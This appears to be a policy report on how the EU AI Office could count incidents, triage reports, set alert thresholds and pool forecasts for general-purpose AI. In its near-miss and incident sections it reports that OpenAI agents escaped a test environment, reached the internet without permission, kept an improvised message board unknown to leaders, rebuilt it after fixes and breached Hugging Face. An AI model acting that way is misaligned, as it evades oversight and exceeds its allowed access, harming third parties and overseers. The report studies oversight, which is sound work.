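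In the other case, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. OpenAI says the agents used it for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that they had looked for weaknesses to exploit. The AI Office knew about this case but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* of 18 September. (The same article says that OpenAI didn't report the wiki either. The Commission had publicly said otherwise eleven days before, so this is probably a mistake.)

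The Office therefore got a report about an event that may not have needed one, and none about an event that outsiders considered an attempted attack. A count of formal reports would have reflected the judgments of OpenAI's lawyers more than the behavior of its agents. The Office could partly fix this problem by publishing a short list of worked examples, including the wiki and RubyGems cases, and stating whether it expects a report for each.

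The Hugging Face case may yet produce a clearer answer. The Commission is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information, and formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Public collections of incidents

Official incident reports are few and mostly confidential, so researchers rely on public collections. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

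The AI Incident Database relies mainly on people. Anyone can submit a news story or another account, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already recorded. The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. Software gathers news coverage, and a language model summarises each event and explains why it counts as an incident or as a hazard, meaning an event that could have led to harm.

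Automation makes the OECD's monitor fast, but it also produces duplicates. The entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) is dated 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's own statement. A week later the monitor added a second entry on the same incident, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026), and on 19 August it added a third, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), which is about the company's response. The second entry also lists ChatGPT as the system involved, although an unreleased research model did most of the damage, so a count by product would attribute the incident to the wrong one.

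#### Why the count rises

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) examines the OECD monitor's figures from January 2018 to October 2024. The number of incidents and hazards recorded each month rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

Some of that increase is surely real, because far more people use AI now. But the monitor can record only what the press covers, and the press became much more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Suppose exactly 400 incidents happen every month. If journalists write about 5% of them at first and half of them later, the monitor's monthly count rises from 20 to 200, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

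An official can partly correct for growing press attention to AI by dividing the number of incidents by the number of articles about AI in the same newspapers. If AI coverage has tripled and recorded incidents have only doubled, extra attention could explain the whole increase. The correction is crude because a big incident produces many articles. A separate count of deaths would be a useful check, since journalists were probably already quite likely to report a death involving AI in 2018.

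Official counts can have the same problem. If reports to the AI Office double next year, companies may be having more incidents, or they may be reporting more of them after seeing what happened to OpenAI.

### Estimating what is missing

A regulator with two lists of incidents can estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

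Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 incidents are on both. The number of known incidents is 40 + 30 − 12 = 58. To estimate the total, look at the second list. Of its 30 incidents, 12 are also on the first list, which is 40%. If the first list contains 40% of all incidents and has 40 entries, there must be about 100 in all:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. About 42 incidents would be missing from both lists.

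Chance has a large effect when the numbers are this small. The usual 95% range for this example runs from about 65 to 130, so an estimate of 100 shows only that there are probably more incidents than we know of, and perhaps twice as many.

The method also needs several conditions to hold:

- Both lists cover the same period and places, and define an incident in the same way.
- Somebody has removed duplicates and matched the entries correctly. If ten of the 40 entries were repeats, as with the three on Hugging Face, the sum would be 30 × 30 / 12 = 75.
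- Every incident has a similar chance of getting onto a given list.
- Being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other.

The public collections fail the last condition because both draw heavily on the press. Suppose 300 incidents happened and newspapers covered 100 of them. One collection picks up 40 of those 100 and the other picks up 30, with 12 in common. The formula again gives 100, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered. The estimate misses the other 200 because they had no chance of getting onto either list.

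The estimate gets worse if some incidents receive much more coverage than others. Both collections will include the famous cases, so the overlap grows. With 20 incidents in common instead of 12, the estimate falls to 60, although the real number has not changed.

For these reasons, an estimate from two press-based lists is best read as a minimum. The Office could get a better estimate by pairing a press-based list with one from a different source, such as the serious incident reports it receives. If the press list had 40 incidents, the official list had 30, and 3 were on both, the estimated total would be 400. One more match would lower the estimate to 300 and one fewer would raise it to 600, so the Office would need a few years of data before it could draw firm conclusions.

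Even these two lists aren't fully independent. A company may file a report because a journalist has called, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. It may also be more willing to report a problem it expects to stay confidential than one already in the news, which has the opposite effect. An official can test for this by comparing the dates of the reports and articles.

### Near misses

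A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters and usually happen earlier, so they are a better source of warnings. The AI Act doesn't mention them, but Hennis found that the Code of Practice does in three places. It tells signatories to take near misses into account when they identify risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update their model reports. But signatories don't have to report each near miss to the Office.

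There were several before the break-in at Hugging Face:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the improvised message board, and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
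- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed some of the weaknesses and restarted the tests.

The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July, the agents had built a new board. Someone who had seen all three events together would have had a fair chance of stopping the tests before 11 July. It's less certain that the AI Office would have stopped them, because a brief note about agents leaving each other messages might not have alarmed anyone in Brussels either.

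The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The logs should include details that aren't public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out the agent's written reasoning and browsing history. Without those, an investigator can see that an agent broke a rule but often can't tell why.

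Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and they can generally avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. The AI Office could ask an independent body to collect reports of AI near misses on similar terms, remove the company names and pass on the patterns. The Office would give up some chances to punish companies, which seems reasonable when the events did no harm.

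The definition of an incident should be narrow enough that two people would count the same way. "Worrying behaviour by a model" is too vague. A much better definition is "a model reached the internet, or another company's system, by a route that the test did not allow", which would have covered what the team saw in late May.

### Incidents per hour of use

An incident count means little without a denominator, the amount of activity that produced the incidents. Suppose company A logs 40 near misses in a year over 2 million hours of agent work, and company B logs 15 over 300,000 hours. Company A had more near misses, but its rate was 20 per million hours, compared with 50 for company B.

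The count and the rate can also move in opposite directions over time. If A logs 80 near misses the next year while its agents work for 8 million hours, the count has doubled but the rate has halved, from 20 to 10 per million hours. The Office needs the rate to judge whether A's safety practices are improving, and the count to judge how much danger the public faces.

Hours of use are a suitable denominator for agents that work for long periods. The number of test runs is probably better for escapes during testing, and the number of conversations for chatbots. Whichever denominator it chooses, the Office should also record how fast the models work, because an agent that does ten times as much in an hour has ten times as many chances to make a mistake.

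Collecting incident reports doesn't help if a company doesn't notice its own near misses. A company that looks harder will find more of them and appear less safe. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI improved its automatic monitoring to catch more of the behaviour it had missed. If it applies that monitoring to new models, its incident count could jump even if they behave the same as earlier ones.

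The Office can ask companies to stage harmless escapes without telling their monitoring staff, then measure what share the staff miss. Suppose A stages 20 and its staff notice 8, or 40%. Its 40 logged near misses in the first year then suggest that about 100 happened, or 50 per million hours. If B's staff notice every staged escape, the two companies have the same rate, even though A had seemed much safer. Real escapes may be harder to notice than staged ones, so the corrected figure for A could still be too low.

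## Sorting signals and raising an alert

Better monitoring inside the companies will bring the AI Office more reports, on top of the complaints, tips and press stories it already gets. Cebrian and colleagues cite research on a similar problem under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The research found that people's rights protect them less in practice when data protection authorities can't keep up with requests. If the AI Office can't keep up either, it will have to decide what to read first and how strong a signal must be before anyone acts on it.

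### A simulation of an overloaded regulator

Cebrian and colleagues simulated a regulator with enough staff for only half of the incoming work. Its reports come from the general public, organised crowdsourcing (such as public contests to find a model's flaws) and experts.

| | Public | Crowdsourcing | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Average accessibility | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
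| Damage scale | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Average work per report | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Total work a month | 127 | 106 | 128 |

(The averages follow from the probability distributions in the paper. The units of damage and work are arbitrary.)

Accessibility measures, from 0 to 1, how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The damage scale sets the typical severity, although a few reports in each group are far worse than the rest. Five expert reports take about as much work as 25 from the public.

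Each report gets a priority score:

p = ln(1 + a × d)

Here a is accessibility, d is potential damage and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose one report describes a chatbot that easily reveals other customers' orders, with an accessibility of 0.8 and damage of 150. Another describes an obscure way to make a model switch off a factory's alarms, with an accessibility of 0.2 and damage of 2,000.

- Chatbot: ln(1 + 0.8 × 150) = ln(121) = 4.80
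- Factory: ln(1 + 0.2 × 2,000) = ln(401) = 5.99

The factory report goes first. Without the logarithm it would still go first, with 400 against 120, but by a much wider margin.

The margin between scores matters if the regulator picks the set of reports with the highest total score that fits into a month, as the paper's formula does. Suppose the factory report takes ten hours and a report like the chatbot one takes five. Two chatbot reports would fit into the same ten hours and have a total score of 9.6, so the formula would choose them over the factory report. Without the logarithm, it would choose the factory report, which would score 400 against their 240. In the simulation, the reports selected by score took longer than average, so the program probably took the highest scores first. A real office should do the same, because otherwise quick reports will crowd out severe ones.

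The score also ignores how likely a report is to be true. If the Office thought the factory report had a 10% chance of being true and the chatbot report a 90% chance, multiplying each product by that chance would give scores of 3.71 and 4.69 and reverse their order.

The simulation compares four policies for handling reports: in order of arrival, at random, by score, or by score with an adjustment that favours a mix of risk types. Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to work out the regulator's capacity.

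| Policy | Average damage per report handled | Average work per report | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest score first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Score and variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

At these averages, the regulator could handle about 21 reports a month if it took them in order of arrival, but only 16 if it sorted them by score, because severe reports take longer. Even so, sorting by score would let it address more than twice as much damage for the same work. The policy that adds variety loses little of this benefit, so it looks like the better choice for an office that has to watch for many types of risk.

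### How sorting by score can silence the public

Experts' reports mostly get higher scores, so the regulator handles a larger share of them than it would in order of arrival. Cebrian and colleagues then let this affect how willing each group is to report:

I(next month) = I + γ × (π − β) × I

I is the group's incentive to report, π is the share of its reports that the regulator handles, β is the share the group expects it to handle, and γ sets how fast people react. Suppose the public expects the regulator to handle half its reports (β = 0.5), but the regulator handles only 30% (π = 0.3), and γ is 0.5. The incentive then falls by 10% a month. If the number of reports follows the incentive, the public's reports drop from 25 a month to about 12 within seven months.

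In the simulation, the experts' incentive rose while those of the public and crowdsourcing fell. Security and alignment problems became rarer because the regulator dealt with them, but content moderation and user experience problems came back. An official who looked only at the number of reports might conclude that these recurring problems were going away, when people had just stopped reporting them.

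Nearly all the model's inputs are assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues chose the report rates, workloads and damage scales to roughly resemble earlier studies, and the damage scale accounts for much of the experts' lead. However, a table in the supplement gives experts a scale of 250, half the figure in the main text. The simulated experts never report privacy, misinformation or bias, although real experts do, so nobody replaces the public when it stops reporting them. On the other hand, the model doesn't let a group's incentive fall below 0.5, although in reality people may stop reporting altogether.

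The simulation therefore shows how sorting could silence the public, but can't say how likely this is or how fast it would happen.

#### The check on ChatGPT conversations

Cebrian and colleagues also tried the score on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. They treated each of the 152,296 conversations marked as toxic as a report. They calculated damage as 500 times the highest rating from Detoxify, a program that detects abusive language. Accessibility rose with the number of turns in the conversation, up to ten.

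Sorting by score dealt with high-damage conversations earlier than order of arrival did, which is true almost by definition because damage is part of the score. The test compared only these two policies, and the conversations have no reporters who could become discouraged, so it provides no evidence about silencing.

Detoxify's ratings are also a poor measure of danger. A ten-turn exchange of insults with a toxicity rating of 0.9 would score 6.1, while a polite two-turn request for help with a dangerous virus, rated 0.02, would score 1.1. An office that automated its sorting this way would prioritize rude conversations over dangerous ones.

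#### Reserving time for low scores

The Office could guard against silencing without much extra work by reserving perhaps a fifth of its reading time for randomly chosen low-scoring reports and telling everyone who files a report what happened to it. Staff can also use the random sample to estimate how many serious reports the score misses. If they read 50 of 900 low-scoring reports and find two serious ones, there are probably about 36 among the 900, although the 95% range runs from about 4 to 120.

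### Why rare dangers produce false alarms

Suppose the Office gets 1,000 signals, of which 10 point to a real danger. A filter catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990.

- Real signals flagged: 90% of 10 = 9
- Harmless signals flagged: 5% of 990 = about 49

The filter flags about 58 signals, and only 9 of them, or 15%, are real. The share is this low even though the filter is right 95% of the time, because harmless signals outnumber real ones 99 to 1. Even a small error rate among the harmless signals produces more false alarms than real ones.

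Catching more of the real signals would hardly make the alarms more reliable. Even if the filter caught all 10, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the share of harmless signals it flags from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms to 48%. The Office should therefore put most of its effort into ruling out harmless signals quickly, for example by checking whether the model in a report exists and whether anyone can reproduce the problem.

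A second check on the 58 flagged signals helps even more. If it is as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes, about 8 real signals and 2 or 3 harmless ones remain. But it must use different evidence. Two newspaper articles based on the same blog post count as one signal, and a second official who has read the first official's notes may just agree with them.

The filter also missed one real signal, which is now among about 940 harmless ones. If staff read 100 of these at random, they have only about an 11% chance of finding it. Random reading is a good way to discover that the filter misses a whole type of problem, but staff can't rely on it to find a single rare danger.

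### Setting the threshold from the costs

Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost compared with a miss. Let p be the chance that a signal is real, F the cost of acting on a false one, and M the harm the Office would prevent by acting on a real one. Acting is worthwhile when:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose checking a false signal costs €10,000 in staff time, and missing a real one costs €500,000. The Office should then check a signal if its chance of being real is above 10,000 / 510,000, or about 2%. It should therefore check all the flagged signals, which each have a 15% chance of being real, and can leave the others, which each have a chance of about 0.1%.

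Stronger measures need a higher threshold. If wrongly ordering a company to withdraw a model costs €2 million, the same danger would justify the order only at a probability above 80%, and the regulator would also need the evidence the law requires for a binding measure. The same signal can therefore justify a phone call but fall far short of justifying a withdrawal. A regulator that uses one threshold for all measures will either investigate too few signals or impose severe measures too often.

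The same costs can help the Office decide how strict to make the filter. Here are three settings for the 1,000 signals:

| Filter | Real signals missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs €500,000 | Total cost if a miss costs €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 | 10 | €2.1 million | €40.1 million |
| Medium: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1 | 49 | €1.0 million | €10.5 million |
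| Loose: catches 98%, wrongly flags 30% | 0.2 | 297 | €3.1 million | €5.0 million |

The medium filter is cheapest for the smaller danger, and the loose filter is cheapest for the larger one. But the figures in the last row hold only if staff check all of the roughly 307 flags. If they have time for only 60, about 247 of the signals flagged by the loose filter will go unchecked.

Nobody knows precisely how much harm a missed danger would cause, and for a catastrophe the estimate could be almost any number. The calculation is still useful because officials have to write their estimate down. If two of them disagree about a threshold, they can see whether they disagree about how likely the danger is or about how bad it would be.

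### Testing warnings against past crises

To estimate the chance that a signal is real, a regulator has to know how often similar signals were right in the past. Banking supervisors work this out by taking decades of data from many countries, marking the years that were followed by a banking crisis within, say, three years, and counting how often an indicator gave a warning in those years and in the others.

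Suppose the data cover 25 countries for 40 years each, and 90 of these 1,000 country-years came shortly before a crisis. An indicator gives a warning in 60 of the 90 and in 140 of the other 910. It catches two-thirds of the pre-crisis country-years, but 70% of its warnings are false. Supervisors repeat the count for different indicators and thresholds, then pick the combination of indicator and threshold whose errors they find most acceptable.

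The best-known indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. It measures how far the debts of households and businesses, as a share of GDP, have risen above their long-term trend. If they owe 170% of GDP and the trend is 158%, the gap is 12 percentage points. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses the gap as a guide for setting the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a boom. The Committee's guidance is to start the buffer at a gap of 2 points and bring it to full size at 10.

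Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the gap was one of the best single indicators of past banking crises, often giving warning years ahead. The share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments was a better indicator shortly before a crisis. Both predicted crises clearly better than chance but also gave false alarms.

The gap can also miss risks. German banks lost heavily in 2008 on American mortgage investments even though Germany had had no credit boom, so a national indicator could not have warned of these losses. After a long boom, the trend is so high that the gap can stay negative for years. Supervisors therefore treat the gap as a reason to discuss the buffer, but make the decision themselves.

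### Mehta's two-layer warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning system for AI based on the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The system covers the models that companies use internally.

The first layer gets warnings to people who can act on them. Company test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's training. A government coordinator sorts the reports by severity and passes them to one of four expert groups: cyber, biological and chemical, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group has agreed in advance how to respond in an emergency, for example by disconnecting a model from the network.

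The coordinator also looks for patterns across companies. One example is a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) that works on models from two or more companies within the same reporting period. No single company could see that pattern alone.

The second layer decides how strict the safeguards for a model should be. It uses three measures, the first of which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

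ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. C is the training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, with A and R measured from 0 to 1 against the most autonomous and most widely used models in the sector. Mehta works through an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a company:

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The company has disclosed only some of what the model can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The system uses these upper values, so a company that discloses less gets a worse score. For Model X, the upper values give 6.4 × 10^25, which moves it into the strictest tier.

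| Measure | Model X | Limit for the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10^25 | The tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted hours of expert testing | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Consistency of safe behaviour under pressure | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Testers spent 1,680 hours on Model X. But the company's own team did 1,200 of these, and Mehta counts only 30% of that team's hours because the team isn't independent. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the company would need about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, or 412 from fully independent testers with full access. Until outsiders have evaluated the model, the company has to isolate it further, stop it from writing to the systems that build its software, and give it no new users or tools.

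Mehta also wants a Capability Surge Index, an equivalent of the credit-to-GDP gap that would rise when ECAR grows quickly across the leading companies. The coordinator would have to respond to it publicly but could decide whether to tighten the safeguards.

The index is flawed because A and R are relative. If every company's models became twice as autonomous next year, A would stay the same for all of them, and the index would miss a change it is meant to detect. Mehta adds benchmark trends and dangerous-capability test results to the index, which would probably pick up the change. An absolute scale for autonomy, such as the time horizon, would be simpler.

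### Few past crises to learn from

Mehta ran no experiments, and the weights and limits are placeholders. Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. Auditors can't check AI capability on a balance sheet, and no market continuously prices a company's AI risk. AI advances within weeks or months, while credit booms take years. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has a similar remedy once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers might make the regulator feel safer than it is.

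The lack of past AI crises is probably the biggest obstacle. If an indicator gave a warning before 20 of 30 banking crises, its true success rate is probably between 47% and 83%. If it gave a warning before two of three AI incidents, the range is 9% to 99%, which is too wide to be much use to a supervisor. It's also easy to find an indicator that fits three incidents in hindsight, since hundreds of numbers were rising in 2026.

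Counting hits and false alarms still works if the Office applies it to smaller, more common events. It could test whether a run of near misses at a company is followed by a reportable incident within six months. It could also test officials on old cases, for example by disguising OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, which came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, mixing it with fifty ordinary alerts, and asking which ones warrant a phone call. The ordinary alerts are needed to measure false alarms, because an official who flagged everything would also catch the OpenAI alert.

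Small events may not predict large ones well, since the causes can differ. For catastrophic risks, the Office will mostly have to reason from how the harm could come about, and use a low threshold for actions that take little effort, such as asking a question.

### The qualified alert

The AI Office can follow up a signal whenever it likes, but it can also decide to ignore one. The scientific panel can demand a decision by sending a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, which the Commission reproduces in European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" one of two things:

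- A general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level.
- A model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

The panel can use the first ground even if the model isn't on the systemic-risk list. It can use the second to point out a model missing from the list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes that such an alert can lead the Commission to designate the model. An alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and reasons behind it.

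The European Commission's 2025 rules for the panel let members start preparing an alert at any time without the Office's permission. They aren't paid for this work, because the rules provide pay only for tasks the Office has requested. If they need information from a company, a member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task must first get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, and the Office can still refuse the request. Some alerts will therefore have to rely on public evidence.

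A simple majority of all the members, which is 31, must agree to issue the alert. This seems rather high. Perhaps five members know enough about biological weapons to judge a warning about them, and they would have to persuade 26 others. An alert only obliges the Office to look into the matter, so a false one does little harm compared with missing a real risk, and requiring the support of a third of the members would be more sensible. The case for a majority is that an alert could damage the company if it became public, and that the Office might stop taking alerts seriously if many were weak.

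The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It can request information from the provider, evaluate the model or require measures, but must inform the AI Board first. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. It can also ask the panel for more details, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies them, so the Office could use these requests to delay its decision.

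The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic and discussions about the scope of its first work, but no alert. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up those questions with evaluations, fines and even removal from the market, and doesn't mention an alert either. The panel could have issued one that wasn't made public, because the Commission's rules don't explicitly require publication. But it had little reason to use an alert on the summer's incidents, since the Office was already asking the companies about them.

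## Forecasting, scenarios and horizon scanning

A qualified alert concerns a danger that somebody already suspects. To prepare for dangers that may appear in a year or two, the AI Office can use three tools:

- A probability forecast answers a precise question, such as "How likely is it that an open-weight model will solve half of these hacking tasks by 31 December 2027?" It helps the Office decide when to start preparing.
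- A scenario is a detailed story about one way events could go. Officials test a plan against several of them when they can't put sensible probabilities on what might happen, which planners call deep uncertainty.
- Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that no existing indicator covers. It gives officials new things to forecast and new scenarios to try.

### The plan to pool companies' forecasts

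Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already have to make forecasts. They sort each major risk into tiers according to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Under Measure 1.1, each company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. It may also draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other providers.

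In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, took up this last option. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission was considering aggregate, industry-wide forecasts that would also cover computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data. Providers would submit estimates perhaps twice a year, and whoever ran the exercise would anonymise and pool them. Digital Watch describes the estimates as a proposal too, but only the pooling is new, because signatories had already accepted a duty to make estimates in July 2025.

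The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. CADE's account of the Taskforce's next meeting, in July, doesn't mention forecasts.

Updating forecasts twice a year seems about right. The Code requires a company to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, but if the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a year-old forecast is based on models that could only complete tasks an eighth as long as current models can.

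The pool of companies would be small, which weakens anonymity. The Code's chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Meta was not among the 29 signatories when the Office set up the Taskforce, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. If three companies take part and the published average is 30%, the company that answered 10% can work out that the other two average 40%.

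The Office could compare the companies' answers with those of outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, launched a panel of 339 AI experts in November 2025 and surveys them roughly every month. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, or about $1,600 per expert a year if the grant covers the whole cost. The Office could put a few of its own questions to such a panel fairly cheaply. If the experts expected a dangerous capability in 2027 and the companies said 2030, the Office could ask the companies to explain the difference.

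### Tiers that mean different things

The companies' current estimates would be hard to pool because each company defines its own tiers. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the highest cyber tier if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Experts could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened".

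METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a much clearer cyber tier. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, so anyone with the challenges can check whether a model has reached it.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a tier, and has sometimes assumed that one had because it couldn't rule that out. This caution is sensible, but it gives the company some control over whether its own forecast comes true. The Office should write a few questions that apply to all the companies and have someone outside them decide the answers.

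### Pooling the answers

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of the same event at 10, 20 and 60%. The median, the middle answer, is 20%. The mean is 30%. The third common method averages the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- 10% → 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111
- 20% → 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- 60% → 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives 0.347. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.347 / 1.347, or about 26%.

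Averaging odds this way often works well when the forecasters are honest, but a single extreme answer can ruin it:

| Third answer | Median | Mean | Averaged odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 43% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 3% |

A company that wanted to calm the regulator could answer 0.1% and pull the result from 26% down to 3%. The median is therefore safer when the companies answering have a stake in the result, but it hides a lone company that knows something the others don't. The organisation that collects the answers should keep the names, so that it can ask the company that said 60% for its reasons and pass them on anonymously.

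All three methods assume that everyone is forecasting the same event. Under Measure 1.1, each company forecasts its own models. If companies A, B and C give their own models a 10, 20 and 60% chance of passing a tier next year, the Office mainly needs to know how likely it is that at least one of them will. If the companies' chances are independent, the answer is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.71

The companies use similar chips and methods, so their successes are probably correlated, and the real figure is likely between 60% and 71%. An official who reported the median would give the Commission a figure of 20%.

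### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If one forecaster says 80%, another says 10% and the event happens, the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. A score on one question is weak evidence of skill, since an event correctly given an 80% chance will still not happen one time in five, so the Office would need to average scores over dozens of questions.

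The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. A company that believes an event has a 60% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if it forecasts 60%, and 0.33 if it forecasts 30%. But it may accept the slightly worse score if a low forecast keeps regulators away.

### Reasons to shade an answer

A company may name a late date because its framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and an early date would raise the question of why they aren't ready. An early date could also help a plaintiff argue later that the company had foreseen the danger. A company raising money, however, might prefer an early date because it makes the next model sound impressive. A company that wants to avoid being wrong can give a wide range, such as "between 2027 and 2035".

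Anonymity reduces the temptation to impress investors, but it also protects a company whose forecasts are always wrong. Giving each company an anonymous ID would make it possible to track its accuracy over several years. The Code also tries to encourage frankness. Under one of its recitals (Samwald et al.), the Office treats what signatories tell it about future developments as "subject to change", so a missed date shouldn't count against a company by itself.

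Forecasts of events ten years away can't be scored soon enough to help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists methods for encouraging truthful long-run forecasts among the institute's projects. In one method, forecasters earn points for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, which the organisers can check the same week. This could work for a panel of experts, but companies would probably learn to predict each other's evasive answers rather than forecast truthfully.

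A company's own plans are probably the best check on its forecast. If it tells the Office that it expects to reach the next tier in 2029 but has scheduled the extra security for spring 2027, the 2027 date is more believable. The Office could formally request those plans.

### How past AI forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, to estimate catastrophic risks and nearer-term developments. By 2025, it could score some of the answers. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The Brier scores for that question are 0.95 for the superforecasters and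 0.84 for the experts.

The forecasters also put probabilities on how well models would do on three benchmarks by June 2025. The experts had given a 21% chance to the result models actually achieved on a mathematics test, 25% on a general knowledge test and 44% on a reading test. The superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. These misses shouldn't count as three separate failures, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would get all three wrong. On the tournament's other near-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

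Other forecasts from the past decade include some that were too bold:

| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 | Paid forecasters on the Hypermind platform, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on the MMLU knowledge test by June 2022 | The same forecasters | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| When AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | Biosecurity experts and superforecasters, 2024–25 | Mostly 2030 or later | April 2025 |
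| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| When AI reads medical scans better than radiologists | The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Within five years | Hospitals still rely on radiologists |

The virology result should worry a regulator most, because developers were probably training the model that passed the test while the forecasters were completing the survey.

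Extrapolating a trend was more accurate than most of the experts' forecasts, but it also underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months implied a horizon of about three hours by early February 2026. The faster pace METR had seen since 2024, doubling every four months, implied about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, with an error range that includes seven hours but not three. An official who relied on the long-run trend would have had an estimate about four times too low within a year.

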